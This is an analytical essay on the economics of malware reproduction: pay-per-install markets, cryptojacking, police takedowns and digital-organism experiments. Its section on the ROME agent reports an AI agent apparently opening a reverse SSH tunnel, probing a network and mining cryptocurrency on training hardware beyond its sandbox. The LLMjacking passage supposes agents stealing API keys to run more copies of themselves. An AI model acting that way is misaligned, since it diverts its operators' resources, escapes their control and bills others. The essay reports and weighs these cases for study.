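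Between August 2010 and February 2011, researchers collected 1,060,895 programs, of which 9,153 were distinct. The total is a poor measure of the market's size because they requested programs often and usually received one they already had. They identified the programs by running them in a sealed laboratory network and grouping them by the traffic each produced. The August collection contained 57 families of malware, including programs for sending spam, stealing passwords and faking clicks on advertisements.

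They then compared the August collection with a security company's list of the 20 most common malware families from a few months earlier. Twelve of the 20 were in the collection, three were uncertain, and five were missing, including the worm Conficker. They had not infiltrated every service, so the number of these families distributed through the market may have been higher. But a family's presence in the collection shows only that somebody bought installs for it, not what share of its infected machines came from the market.

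Several parties could install malware on the same machine in quick succession. When Caballero and colleagues ran one LoaderAdv downloader under supervision, it downloaded other malware, including downloaders for the rival service GoldInstall, which then fetched more programs. The process took less than ten minutes.

### Installs with a consent screen

A more respectable version of the trade, commercial pay-per-install, developed alongside this one. When someone installs a free program, a screen offers them other software, and the makers of that software pay each time an offer is accepted. Two studies examined this market in 2016.

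Thomas, Elices Crespo and colleagues followed four large pay-per-install networks for a year in *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*. Most of the software the networks distributed came from companies that inserted advertisements into web pages, changed browser settings or sold dubious "clean-up" tools. Google's Safe Browsing service issued over 60 million warnings a week about such downloads and the sites that offered them, nearly three times as many as for malware.

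Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero, in *Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services*, studied antivirus records from 3.9 million computers over the 19 months up to July 2014. They found unwanted programs on 54 percent of the computers. They also identified 24 pay-per-install services, which accounted for about a quarter of the downloads they could trace to a signed program. This market was largely separate from the criminal one. Only about 11,000 of some 40 million downloads of unwanted programs came from well-known malware.

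Installs with a consent screen cost far more than silent ones, which happen without the owner's informed consent.

| Region | Silent install, 2011 | Commercial install, June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10–18 cents | 70 cents–$2.00 |
| United Kingdom | 10–18 cents | 40 cents–$1.50 |
| Other European countries | 2–16 cents | 3–50 cents |
| Cheapest regions | 0.7–0.8 cents | 1–3 cents |

The columns are not strictly comparable because Caballero and colleagues report what clients paid, usually quoted per thousand machines, while Kotzias and colleagues report what services paid affiliates. Both sets of prices are old and may be far from today's.

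### When a bought machine pays for the next

Kotzias and colleagues remark that buyers have to earn enough from their installs to cover the cost. Let *y* be a machine's average daily earnings for the client, L the average number of days before the client loses it, and *p* the price of an install. The machine pays for its replacement when

yL > p

The earlier budget equation applies here with a running cost of zero, because the victim pays for the electricity and connection. The install price *p* is the founding cost *k*, and L is 1/δ. If the client spends everything it earns on more machines, then R0 = yL/p and g = y/p − 1/L.

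The example prices are 15 cents per install in the United States and 0.8 cents in a cheap country, both within the 2011 ranges. The average time a client keeps a machine, 20 days, and the daily earnings in the table are assumptions.

| Machine | Daily earnings | Lifetime earnings | R0 | Client's population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 15 cents | 0.5 cents | 10 cents | 0.67 | halves in 42 days |
| US, 15 cents | 2 cents | 40 cents | 2.7 | doubles in 8 days |
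| cheap country, 0.8 cents | 0.5 cents | 10 cents | 12.5 | doubles in 29 hours |
| cheap country, 0.8 cents | 0.02 cents | 0.4 cents | 0.5 | halves in 28 days |

An American machine is worth buying if it earns the client more than 0.75 cents a day, compared with 0.04 cents for a machine in the cheaper country. A client that earns half a cent a day from a machine in either country should therefore buy only in the cheaper one.

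Clients' purchases in 2010 fit this reasoning. Rustock, which sent spam, needed little more than an internet address, and Caballero and colleagues found that its operators had no geographical preference. Fake antivirus software has to frighten people in a language they read and then take their money, and the operators of one such program, Securitysuite, favoured Europe and the United States. But if location doesn't affect earnings, the rule favours cheap machines over an even spread. Rustock's operators may have had reasons to buy more expensive ones, or they may not have paid the listed prices.

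The threshold may also help explain why commercial installs cost more. Thomas and colleagues describe how the companies behind advertisement injectors earn back what they initially spent for as long as the user keeps the program installed. Commercial software may stay on a machine longer because users have nominally agreed to it and antivirus companies call it unwanted rather than malicious. A longer stay raises L and the price a buyer can afford.

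Clean-up tools bring in their income in one payment. Thomas and colleagues report that subscriptions cost $30 to $40 and that one company promised its affiliates a 70 percent commission. An affiliate who earns 70 percent of a $35 sale and pays $1.50 for each American install breaks even if about 6 percent of users subscribe. At the 30 percent commission that another company offered, the break-even rate is 14 percent.

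Selling the same machine several times can push clients below the threshold. Caballero and colleagues note that every additional program makes the owner more likely to notice something wrong and clean the machine. If two more clients' programs cut the average life of an infection from 20 days to 10, an American machine that earns a client 2 cents a day is worth 20 cents to that client instead of 40, and R0 falls from 2.7 to 1.3. The affiliate and the service earn money from each extra install, while the clients already on the machine lose income.

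### Loader services and the police

The trade still existed in 2026. That September, *Untracked Nightmares* (Dudas, 2026) described a pay-per-install network that Dudas had investigated for the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to IntelFusions' *YouTube gaming channels fed a two-year malware market* (2026), the network's operator had been auctioning access to infected machines for at least two years, and several buyers could get access to the same machine. The investigation identified more than 10,000 distinct samples of the network's loader, a program that fetches other malware, like the downloaders of 2010.

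Other criminals rent out the malware itself. The Hacker News' *Amadey and StealC Malware* (2026) gives a price of $300 per month for StealC, which steals passwords. Because the subscription is a fixed cost, the cost per machine falls as the number of machines grows. With 100 machines, it comes to 10 cents per machine per day, which would make every client in the table above unprofitable. With 100,000 machines, it comes to a hundredth of a cent per machine per day.

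Since 2024, European and North American police have attacked loaders and related services in a campaign called Operation Endgame. The first round, in May 2024, led to four arrests and took down more than 100 servers, as eucrim's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers* reports. One target was Smokeloader, a botnet that sold installs. Police also seized a database of its customers, and five arrests followed in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Europol Targets Customers of Smokeloader Pay-Per-Install Botnet*. The Hacker News' *Europol Arrests Five SmokeLoader Clients* (2025) reports that the customers had used their access to record keystrokes, deploy ransomware and mine cryptocurrency, among other things.

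Operators have repeatedly rebuilt after police takedowns. Police shut down the Bumblebee loader in May 2024 and targeted it again a year later (Riehle 2025, *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*). That round also targeted successor groups that had emerged since the first. *Operation ENDGAME Strikes Again* (Albania Daily News) reports that the 2025 round led to 20 arrest warrants and the takedown of about 300 servers and 650 domains.

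StealC came back even faster. In June 2026 police acted against it and two other services, and Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports 326 servers and 142 domains neutralised. StealC's operators adapted their infrastructure and restarted it, according to Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame*. Police took another 102 StealC servers in November, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). Infobae's *Desmantelan redes de malware que robaban contraseñas* (2026) notes that Europol's announcement of the November action mentioned no arrests.

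Caballero and colleagues anticipated much of this in 2011, arguing that cleaning up a botnet achieves little if its operator can buy a new one. At the prices used above, 100,000 replacement machines would cost $800 in the cheap country and $15,000 in the United States. They thought the pay-per-install services were better targets, because there seemed to be far fewer of them than malware families. But they expected services that were shut down to be easy to recreate, so they recommended finding and arresting the people who ran them.

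Closing a service does more lasting damage to its clients if they have nowhere else to buy. They then gain no new machines, and with an average machine life of 20 days, their populations halve every two weeks. If a rival service is open, the closure harms them only to the extent that it raises the price. Prosecuting customers adds a risk to every purchase, whoever the seller is.

The record of Operation Endgame supports Caballero and colleagues' warning about rebuilding, but it can't show how large the market would have been without police action. Presse Augsburg reports 47 arrest warrants and more than €270 million in assets seized or frozen since 2024. These measures may have deterred people who never appear in the statistics.

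### Whose population is growing

If an affiliate infects a machine and three clients buy it, the machine belongs to four populations. The affiliate's population grew by contact, and each client's grew by purchase. If the machine was already part of the affiliate's botnet, the sales added three copies of clients' programs but did not increase the total number of infected machines.

The buyer's growth therefore follows the budget equation, even though every machine it controls was acquired by infection. If software spent its own earnings in this market, that would count as resource-purchased reproduction, although all of its computing would be stolen. In the cases described here, a person makes the purchase. If a client keeps the profit instead of buying more machines, the population can shrink despite a calculated R0 of 12.5.

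Money limits a client only while affiliates have enough machines to sell. The client that doubles every 29 hours would go from 1,000 machines to 140,000 in less than nine days. The Brussels Times' *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting ‘cybercrime-as-a-service’ networks* cites Microsoft's estimate that Amadey and StealC were linked to just over 140,000 infected computers in two weeks of May 2026. A client growing that fast would soon buy machines as fast as affiliates could infect them, and contact would then limit its growth too.

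The price connects the two populations before that point. Patching makes infected machines harder to obtain, so affiliates are likely to charge more for them. A client that earns 40 cents from each American machine stops growing if the price rises from 15 cents to 40. When clients pay more, affiliates can also put more effort into infecting machines. The contact rate β in the epidemic equations therefore depends partly on the clients' income, whereas a worm's code determines how often it probes.

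Some participants both bought and sold installs. Caballero and colleagues found that one LoaderAdv affiliate had been a GoldInstall client for four days, paying it to install his own LoaderAdv downloader. They suspected that he was exploiting a price difference. If GoldInstall charged 5 cents per machine and LoaderAdv paid 8, each install would earn enough to buy the next, with 3 cents left over. The downloader would keep spreading without further investment until the prices changed or a service refused to pay.

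## Cryptojacking and other malware that earns money

Buyers of infected machines need a way to make money from them, and mining cryptocurrency is one of the most direct. Miners do the calculations that secure a currency's record of transactions, and the currency's network rewards them with coins. *Cryptojacking* is mining on other people's machines without permission, so that the victims pay for the hardware and electricity. Mining makes money from a victim's processor, whereas older schemes, such as spam and click fraud, make it from the victim's internet address. Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues draw this contrast in their slides for *Botcoin* (2014), the first large-scale study of botnets that mine Bitcoin.

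### Earning, spreading and reinvesting

Malware can earn money without spreading by itself, and it can do both without spending any of the money on further spread.

| Program | Earns money | Spreads by itself | Earnings pay for spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | no | yes | no |
| mining script in a web page | yes | no | no |
| worm that mines, with an owner who keeps the coins | yes | yes | no |
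| miner whose owner buys more installs | yes | no | yes, if the owner chooses |
| miner that buys its own installs (hypothetical) | yes | no | yes |

Income affects the birth rate only when some of it pays for spread. Suppose each machine earns *y* per day and a share *x* of this goes on installs at price *p*. If the program also spreads as a worm, the two routes add up:

b = βV + xy/p

When the owner of a mining worm keeps all the coins, x is zero. If the coin price doubles, the owner earns more, but the worm spreads no faster. The American machine from the previous section earns 2 cents a day for 20 days, or 40 cents in total, and costs 15 cents to replace. An owner who buys installs of this kind therefore has to spend at least 37.5 percent of the takings on new machines to keep their number steady.

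Alibaba Cloud found that nine of the ten most active mining trojans in its 2019 data spread as worms. Every copy earns money, but these worms still need vulnerable hosts to spread, as Code Red did.

Cryptominers also compete for hosts more directly than most malware, because two miners on one machine have to share its processor. Trend Micro reports that the code of two rival groups, Kinsing and TeamTNT, removes other groups' miners from the machines it takes over. This brings mining worms closer to epidemic models in which infection with one strain keeps out the others.

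Income can still affect spread indirectly, through people's decisions. Bitcoin rose from $3,000 to $14,000 in 2019, and Guo reports in *Learn the Strategies and Tactics of Cryptocurrency Mining Trojans* that the money drew more criminal groups into mining. New groups start new populations of malware and look for new ways into machines, but the earnings of existing copies don't fund this work.

### Tracing the coins

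Bitcoin's transactions are public, so Huang and colleagues could study mining malware by following payments on the ledger. UC San Diego reported that the big operators each collected between a few hundred and a few thousand bitcoin from December 2011 to November 2013. The total is less clear because *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) gives two figures: at least 4,500 bitcoin, worth about $3.2 million in 2014, and 14,979 bitcoin in its table of earlier studies.

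UC San Diego also reports that most operators moved their bitcoin to exchanges, where they could trade it for ordinary money. This suggests that humans took the profit, although they could have spent some of it on more machines. Krebs on Security's *Botcoin* describes an affiliate programme that paid people for mass installs of mining bots.

Each machine earned an average of one cent per day, according to Pollard and Roetzel's *Bitcoin*, a set of student slides about the study. Over the 20-day life assumed earlier, that comes to 20 cents, 5 cents more than the price of an American install. The slides are a weak source, but if the figure is right, an owner who bought American machines for mining alone had little left after paying for them.

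Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil had a harder task because criminals had moved to Monero, a currency that hides its transactions. They instead used payment records from *mining pools*, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. The malware carries a wallet address or another identifier so that the pool can pay the criminals their share. The researchers extracted these identifiers from malware samples, partly by running the samples in a sealed environment. Many pools publish how much they have paid to each wallet, and the researchers collected these figures for ten months up to April 2019.

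Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil then grouped samples into campaigns if they shared a wallet, a download server or other infrastructure. The 2,235 Monero campaigns had mined about 741,000 coins, more than 4 percent of all the Monero in circulation, which the researchers valued at $58 million. The dollar figure is uncertain because nobody knows when the criminals sold their coins, if they did. One campaign mined 42,000 coins worth $323,000 on the dates of payment, while another mined 23,000 worth $2 million. The coin count is probably too low because some pools publish nothing. The samples contained nearly 5,000 different email addresses used as identifiers for one such pool, minergate.

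The largest campaign mined 22 percent of the coins, and the top ten mined 60 percent. Most campaigns earned less than 100 coins. The share is 99 percent in the paper's text but 90 percent (2,013 of 2,235) in its breakdown by earnings. Earnings may look more concentrated than they were, because criminals who rented the same unidentified infrastructure could have been counted as a single campaign.

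The payment records end at the wallet, so they can't show what anyone did with the coins, including whether the successful campaigns pulled ahead by buying more machines. Starting early may have helped, since seven of the 15 campaigns that mined over 10,000 coins began in 2014, when Monero was new and fewer miners shared the rewards. Known pay-per-install botnets appeared in only two of the 15, and in 1.7 percent of campaigns overall, though others may have bought installs from sellers the researchers couldn't identify.

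A shortage of money probably didn't limit the largest campaign's growth. One pool operator told the researchers that two of the campaign's wallets had received work from 5,352 and 8,099 internet addresses and had mined 363 and 1,284 coins, respectively. At $54 per coin, the average rate that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil use when they lack dated payments, the wallets earned $3.70 and $8.60 per address. The number of machines may differ from the number of addresses, since several machines can share an address and one machine can use several over time. Still, both amounts are many times the 2011 price of a silent install.

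Mining pools sometimes ban a wallet that too many machines use. On underground forums, criminals advised each other to keep botnets below 2,000 machines, or to hide larger ones behind a proxy that passes on their combined work. Without a proxy, expected income per machine could therefore fall as a botnet grew, even with plenty of machines left to infect.

### When mining stops paying

Bitcoin mining stopped being worthwhile on ordinary computers even though the coins became more valuable. The network issues coins at a roughly fixed rate, and miners receive them in proportion to their computing power. Mining therefore closely resembles the shared pool of demand described earlier, in which each new competitor lowers everyone else's income.

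The new competitors were machines built only for mining. Huang and colleagues mention an operator who claimed to have earned back the $1,500 price of one in less than three weeks in early 2013. At that rate, the machine earned over $71 a day, about as much as 7,000 infected PCs earning a cent a day each. In 2019, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found less than $5,000 in Bitcoin earnings at the pools they checked. Criminals switched to Monero partly because its algorithm was designed to suit ordinary computers.

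A fall in the coin price hurts criminals less than honest miners. Someone who spends 8 cents on electricity to mine 10 cents' worth of coins has to stop if the price halves, but a criminal whose victims pay for the electricity still makes 5 cents. *2018 Cryptocurrency Mining Hijacker Report* (Wu, 2019) states that mining remained the most popular way for hackers to make money in 2018 even though prices had fallen, and this difference may help explain why.

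Coinhive was the main provider of scripts that mined Monero in visitors' web browsers, and its end looks like another test of the effect of lost income. Some site owners used the scripts openly in place of advertising, while others ran them without visitors' consent. Konoth and colleagues, cited by Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, found 1,735 sites with such scripts from various providers and estimated their combined revenue at $188,878 per month, or about $109 per site. Such estimates are rough because they rely on guesses about how many people visit a site and how long they stay.

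A mining script in a browser stops when the visitor leaves the page, and it doesn't start other scripts, so its R0 is zero. If 1,000 people per hour open a page and stay for six minutes, about 100 scripts are running at any moment, all started by new visits. When Coinhive closed in March 2019, the site owners who used it lost both their income and their supplier. Any later fall in the number of scripts would be evidence of how site owners reacted, but not of how mining income affects a population that reproduces.

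Changes to Monero's mining algorithm provide a better test. The algorithm changed in April 2018, October 2018 and March 2019, and each time, miners that weren't updated could no longer earn anything. After the three changes, 72, 89 and 96 percent of the campaigns in Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's data were inactive. These cumulative figures exaggerate the effect, because more than three fifths of the campaigns lasted less than a year anyway. The March 2019 figure is especially uncertain, because the data ended a month later and some operators may have been slow to update.

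The campaigns that mined the most coins were more likely to stay active. Of the 15 that mined over 10,000 coins, five were still active after the April change, and all five remained so after the October change. Among those that mined fewer than 100 coins, the active share fell from 25 percent to 9 percent over the same period.

"Inactive" here means that the pools had stopped paying. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil point out that an outdated miner goes on using the victim's processor, so the copies keep running after they stop earning. A mining worm can go on spreading at the same rate, but a population that grows through bought installs shrinks once its owner stops buying. Unlike copies on rented servers, though, its copies don't shut down for lack of money. Payment records can't confirm these predictions because they don't count infected machines.

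A customer who bought installs but can't update them has to buy new ones after each change. How much this adds to the customer's costs depends on how long machines normally last. The changes came about 170 days apart. If machines last 20 days on average, a customer who keeps a steady number already replaces all of them about eight and a half times between changes, so one extra replacement adds only 12 percent to the cost. If they last 200 days, the extra replacement more than doubles the cost. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil suggest more frequent changes as a countermeasure. By this estimate, those would most hurt campaigns whose machines last longest, unless the operators could update them.

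Banning wallets worked less well. After the researchers reported the largest campaign, a pool banned two of its wallets, and the operator moved to another pool. The campaign's payments fell considerably, but the October algorithm change came at about the same time. The operators of a smaller campaign also switched pools after a ban, and it still received payments after the October change.

### Better machines instead of more machines

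Microsoft (2026) described a campaign in May 2026 whose operators seemed to care more about the value of the machines they infected than the number. They set up fake download sites for hardware tools such as HWMonitor and FurMark, which appeal to people who own powerful graphics processors. Microsoft identified more than 150 of these domains from March onwards. Most victims arrived through manipulated search results, and in April there were also reports of AI chatbots recommending the sites.

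The download contained the real tool and a malicious file that installed remote-access software. The attackers used this software to deliver a program that examined the machine and downloaded one of three graphics-processor miners. The program reported the processor's model, load and temperature to the attackers' server, and stopped mining when the owner was using the machine.

A cryptojacking miner that runs for only part of the day earns less per day but can go unnoticed for longer. Suppose a miner that runs all day earns 6 cents per day and lasts ten days before the computer's owner notices it, while one that runs half the day earns 3 cents per day and lasts 30 days. The first earns 60 cents in total and the second earns 90.

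The malware also checked its six ways of restarting and restored any that were missing. This lowers the removal rate but adds no copies, since each repair only preserves an existing infection. A new infection required another person to download one of the fake tools. Graphics-card owners paid for the attackers' mining, and only the attackers could decide to spend the proceeds on more fake sites.

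### Stolen access to AI models

In 2024 the security company Sysdig named the theft of access to paid AI models *LLMjacking*. A thief who obtains someone's API key can use the model while the owner gets the bill. Unlike a mining program, a stolen key doesn't produce money directly. The thief has to use the model for something profitable or sell the access and keep the proceeds.

Crawley and Tanaka see cryptojacking as a precedent for AI agents that take over computing power to run more agents. An agent that steals access keys to do this needs no income. If each copy finds, on average, more than one usable key before it loses its own, and each key supports one new copy, the population grows. The keys then correspond to vulnerable hosts, and the growth is contact-driven, even though lawful users pay for the same access.

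One key might also support several copies. If each copy cost $20 per day to run, a key with a spending limit of $1,000 per day could support 50. But they would all stop at once if the owner cancelled the key.

### The agent that mined during training

An experimental AI agent called ROME may have started mining cryptocurrency without a criminal directing it. Its Alibaba-affiliated developers described the incident in their paper *Let It Flow* (2025). It reached a wider audience in March 2026 through coverage such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

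According to the paper, a firewall flagged the training servers for probing the internal network and producing traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the alerts recurred over several runs, at times when the agent was calling tools and executing code. In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a network that gives an outside computer a way in. The paper also reports that graphics processors intended for training were mining cryptocurrency. The task prompts contained no requests for tunnelling or mining.

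The matching times are good evidence that the agent's actions triggered the traffic, but they don't establish why. In a LessWrong discussion started by sfv, one commenter suggested that the agent might have installed a malicious software package. The commenter argued that such a tunnel would be almost useless to an agent already running inside Alibaba's cloud but very useful to an outside attacker. Installing a malicious package would also involve a tool call just before the suspicious traffic, so the timing fits this explanation too.

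It is also unclear which model was responsible. The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, but describes it in a section on preparing training data, when the developers were running several language models.

A later statement attributed to Alibaba gave a much milder account, in which a model was investigating unusual processor use for a security audit and simulated a miner to create a suspicious process, all inside an isolated environment. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which says the behaviour went beyond the intended sandbox and diverted real computing power.

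Even so, *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) cites the tunnel and the mining as established facts. It proposes comparing an agent's recorded tool calls with a list of permitted destinations. The comparison could have flagged the tunnel if the agent had opened it with a tool that records the destination, but not if the agent had opened it inside a shell command.

Even if the paper's version is correct, ROME did not fund its own reproduction. The developers' account mentions no wallet, coins received, purchases or further copies. If an outside attacker owned the wallet, this was ordinary cryptojacking in which the attacker got in through an AI agent. To fund its own reproduction, the agent would have had to control the coins and spend them on a machine running another working copy.

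## Digital organisms that compete for processor time

Researchers can count every copy of a program in a simulated computer, whereas payment records from mining pools don't show how many machines are infected. Researchers fill a block of memory with small self-copying programs, decide how the programs share a processor, and see which ones multiply. Processor time is the scarce resource because a program must execute a certain number of instructions to make each copy.

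### Core War

A. K. Dewdney introduced the programming game Core War in 1984. Two programs start at random places in a shared memory, usually of 8,000 addresses, and take turns executing one instruction. A program loses when it can no longer run, typically because its opponent has overwritten its code.

Dewdney's later column, *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory*, describes the winner of the first international tournament, which had 31 entries. MICE has eight instructions. Two of them form a loop that copies the program, one instruction at a time, to a place about 833 addresses away. A "split" instruction then starts the new copy, while the original returns to the beginning to make another.

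A program doesn't get extra turns by splitting. Its processes run in rotation, so if it has ten copies, each runs at a tenth of the speed. Suppose a copy takes 20 turns to make. However many copies there are, together they produce one more every 20 turns, so after 200 turns there are about 11. If every copy had kept its full speed, there would be 1,024, more than would fit in the memory.

Copying protects MICE. In a typical match against a program called CHANG1, "data bombs" destroyed some of MICE's copies, and others shut themselves down after detecting damage to their own code. But there were always more, and one landed on CHANG1's main program and wrecked it. The match was still a draw, because CHANG1 had by then released many one-instruction programs called imps. The imps were slow for the same reason as MICE's copies. Dewdney notes that a thousand imps each move a thousand times slower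 than a single imp would.

A rough calculation shows how many copies such a program can keep going. Suppose its opponent drops a bomb on a random address every third turn. A copy that fills eight of the 8,000 addresses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit by each bomb, so it lasts 3,000 turns on average. The program makes one copy every 20 turns, so the number of copies levels off at 3,000/20 = 150, ignoring copies that land on each other. This is the earlier formula for a shared pool of demand, N = M/(c + kδ), with turns in place of dollars. The pool M is one turn at a time, founding a copy takes k = 20 turns, and keeping it running takes none, so c = 0.

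Killing half of these copies does little lasting harm, because the survivors run twice as fast and together make new copies at the same rate as before. By contrast, cleaning half of the machines infected by a worm halves the number of probes it sends, because each infected machine runs the worm on its own processor.

A better attack on a self-copying program wastes its turns. In a "stun" attack, the opponent plants split instructions instead of data. A copy that runs one starts useless processes, which slow down all the program's other processes. *Replicator Warriors*, a guide for players, describes programs that last a long time because they spread but are vulnerable to stun attacks.

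*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to breed Core War programs. When the researchers just asked the model for a program, the result beat an average of 1.7 percent of 294 human-written programs. They then ran 1,000 rounds of modification and selection against each human program separately. For 96.3 percent of the human programs, at least one evolved program could win or draw, but each evolved program could do so against only 27.9 percent on average, so most were specialists. When the researchers bred each new program against all the previous winners, the programs became more general, and one beat 80 percent of the human programs.

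To keep the search varied, Kumar and colleagues sorted programs by how much memory they touched and how many processes they started, and kept the best in each group. Programs that started many processes did best on average. Among programs that started few, those that touched more memory did better. These averages are only roughly comparable because the programs faced different opponents.

The advantage of running many processes is striking given how little each could do. A program could have up to 8,000 running at once in a battle of 80,000 steps, which would leave each about ten turns. The experiment is therefore good evidence that spreading risk helps a program even when it slows every process down. It is weaker evidence about reproduction, because several processes can run the same copy of the code, and because the scoring rewarded survival and the elimination of opponents, not offspring.

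### Tierra

A Core War program with 150 copies still gets only one player's share of the turns. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which every copy is an organism with its own share of processor time. Ray kept the organisms inside a simulation partly because self-copying code that evolved on real machines might become a virus that was hard to eradicate.

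The organisms live in a block of memory called the *soup*, which holds 60,000 instructions. They can read and run each other's code but can't overwrite it. A "slicer" gives each one a short burst of processor time in turn. When the soup is 80 percent full, a "reaper" starts removing organisms. It generally removes the oldest first, though organisms that make errors move up the queue.

Ray wrote the first organism, the *ancestor*, by hand. It is 80 instructions long and does nothing except reproduce. It finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a free block of memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and starts the copy running. This requires executing 839 instructions the first time and 813 each time after. Starting from one ancestor, the soup reaches the reaper's threshold after about 400,000 executed instructions, with some 375 organisms. Producing them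 takes about 304,000 of those instructions, and most of the rest presumably go into unfinished copies.

Ray's laptop executed about 12 million of these instructions per hour, enough for nearly 15,000 births whether the soup held ten organisms or 300. With 375 organisms, the average lifespan was about a minute and a half. Doubling the computer's speed would double the rates of births and deaths without changing how many organisms the soup could hold. Doubling the size of the soup would double that number, but each organism would get half the processor time and live twice as long.

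Once the reaper starts killing organisms, each one leaves one successor on average, and Ray observed that at first most reproduced only once before they died. The organisms that spread are those that need less processor time to copy themselves. Ray tested this by putting pairs of types together with mutation switched off. One type, 89 instructions long, needed about 40 percent more processor time than normal to copy itself, and a 79-instruction type eliminated it within a million executed instructions. The 79-instruction type took about six million executed instructions to eliminate a 93-instruction type, and it coexisted with types of 80 and 81 instructions. As with the R* rule for bacteria, the competitor that can get by on less has the advantage, though a small difference may not be enough.

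### Parasites that borrow code

Mutations in Tierra also produced organisms that couldn't reproduce alone. Organisms find places in the code by searching for short patterns of instructions. A change to one instruction in the ancestor can turn the pattern that marks its copying routine into the one that marks its end. The organism then measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lack the copying routine.

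Such an offspring can still reproduce if it finds the missing routine in a neighbouring organism's code and runs it there. The host keeps its own memory and processor time, so the parasite harms it only by competing with it. The parasite is a strong competitor, though, because it has less code to copy.

Ray usually limited the search to a distance of 200 to 400 instructions. With a limit of 400 in each direction, a parasite can search about one seventy-fifth of the soup. If hosts are scattered at random, 98 percent of parasites have at least one within reach when there are 300 hosts, 63 percent when there are 75, and about 12 percent when there are ten.

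Parasites that find no host make errors, rise in the reaper's queue and die. The hosts then recover, followed by the parasites, and Ray saw this cycle repeat. The parasite's births depend on the density of hosts, as do those of a worm that scans at random. Unlike a worm, the parasite does not take over its host, and it also needs processor time and free memory of its own. Giving the parasites more processor time would not help those with no host in range.

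Some hosts evolved resistance, and some parasites evolved a way around it. Other organisms, which Ray called *hyper-parasites*, exploited the parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returns control to the parasite. It replaces the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's, and from then on the parasite's processor time produces hyper-parasites.

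Hyper-parasitism is much closer to contact-driven infection, since the hyper-parasite takes over another organism and uses its resources to reproduce. It can also reproduce using its own processor time. In Ray's runs, hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. They then had no parasites left to take over, but they persisted by reproducing on their own.

Parasites can also affect which hosts survive. Ray started a soup with 20 types of host, each a different length, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 types remained, including the parasite. Ray compares the parasite to a keystone species, one whose presence keeps many others in a community. He reports only one run of each kind, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

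### Avida

Every organism in Tierra gets processor time simply for existing. Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993 according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, gives organisms extra processor cycles for completing tasks, such as adding two numbers. The extra cycles let them reproduce faster. If a copy takes 300 cycles to make, an organism that gets 30 cycles per unit of time reproduces every ten units. If it earns another 30 cycles per unit by completing tasks, it reproduces every five.

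Digital organisms that compete for processor time are the closest experimental system to reproduction funded by earnings. An organism needs processor time to copy itself, and the rate at which it gains that time determines how soon it can make the next copy.

Many Avida experiments use logic functions as the tasks. The organisms have only one built-in logic operation, NAND, which gives 0 if two binary digits are both 1 and gives 1 otherwise. They have to build every other function from it. NOT takes one NAND, AND takes two, and OR takes three.

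Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, asked whether organisms could evolve a difficult function through small steps. The ancestor could copy itself but could not perform any logic function. The researchers rewarded nine functions, doubling the reward for each additional NAND a function required. The hardest function, EQU, tests whether two digits are equal and requires five NANDs. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but never in another 50 where only EQU was rewarded.

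Organisms thus became good at tasks that earned a lot of processor time mainly by first evolving the ability to do tasks with smaller rewards. Some mutations that were harmful when they appeared later helped to produce a complex function. A lineage rewarded for only one difficult task might never evolve the ability to do it, however large the reward.

In that experiment, the rewards one organism earned didn't reduce those available to others. Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, limited the resources. They supplied a mixture of resources at different rates to populations of fixed size. The number of species was highest at intermediate supply rates, even though conditions were the same throughout the environment, because an organism's success depended on how many others used the same resources.

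In a simplified example of how this can happen, there are 1,000 organisms and two resources, and no organism can use both. Each organism has a basic claim of 1 on processor time. Using a resource can raise this claim to at most 2, but the organism must share the resource's supply with the other organisms that use it. At the start, 900 organisms use resource A and 100 use resource B.

| Supply of each resource | Claim of an A user | Claim of a B user | Advantage of the rarer type |
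|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.002 | 1.02 | 2% |
| 200 | 1.22 | 2 | 64% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 2 | none |

When the supply is very low, neither resource matters much. When it is very high, there is enough for everyone, so the rarer type gains nothing by using a different resource. At intermediate levels, B users have plenty while they are rare, but A users must compete for theirs, so B users increase until the two types do equally well.

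Phytoplankton coexist on two nutrients for a similar reason. The example suggests that a separate source of income would help a rarer kind of agent that sells its work only while demand was limited.

### Parasites that take processor time

Avida's parasites take more from their hosts than Tierra's do. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman and colleagues, 2014), hosts collect resources by performing any of nine logic functions. A parasite infects a host by performing a function that the host also performs, and then receives part of the host's processor time.

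The function that gets a host processor time therefore also exposes it to infection. A host can escape by switching to a function that few parasites can perform, but adding such a function doesn't help if the host keeps one that the parasites can match. Zaman and colleagues found that hosts evolved more complex functions with parasites than without them.

A related Avida study, *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, describes how such parasites spread. They can't collect resources themselves or move from one host to another. Their offspring land at random on a grid and survive only if they land on a suitable host. Each host can carry only one parasite.

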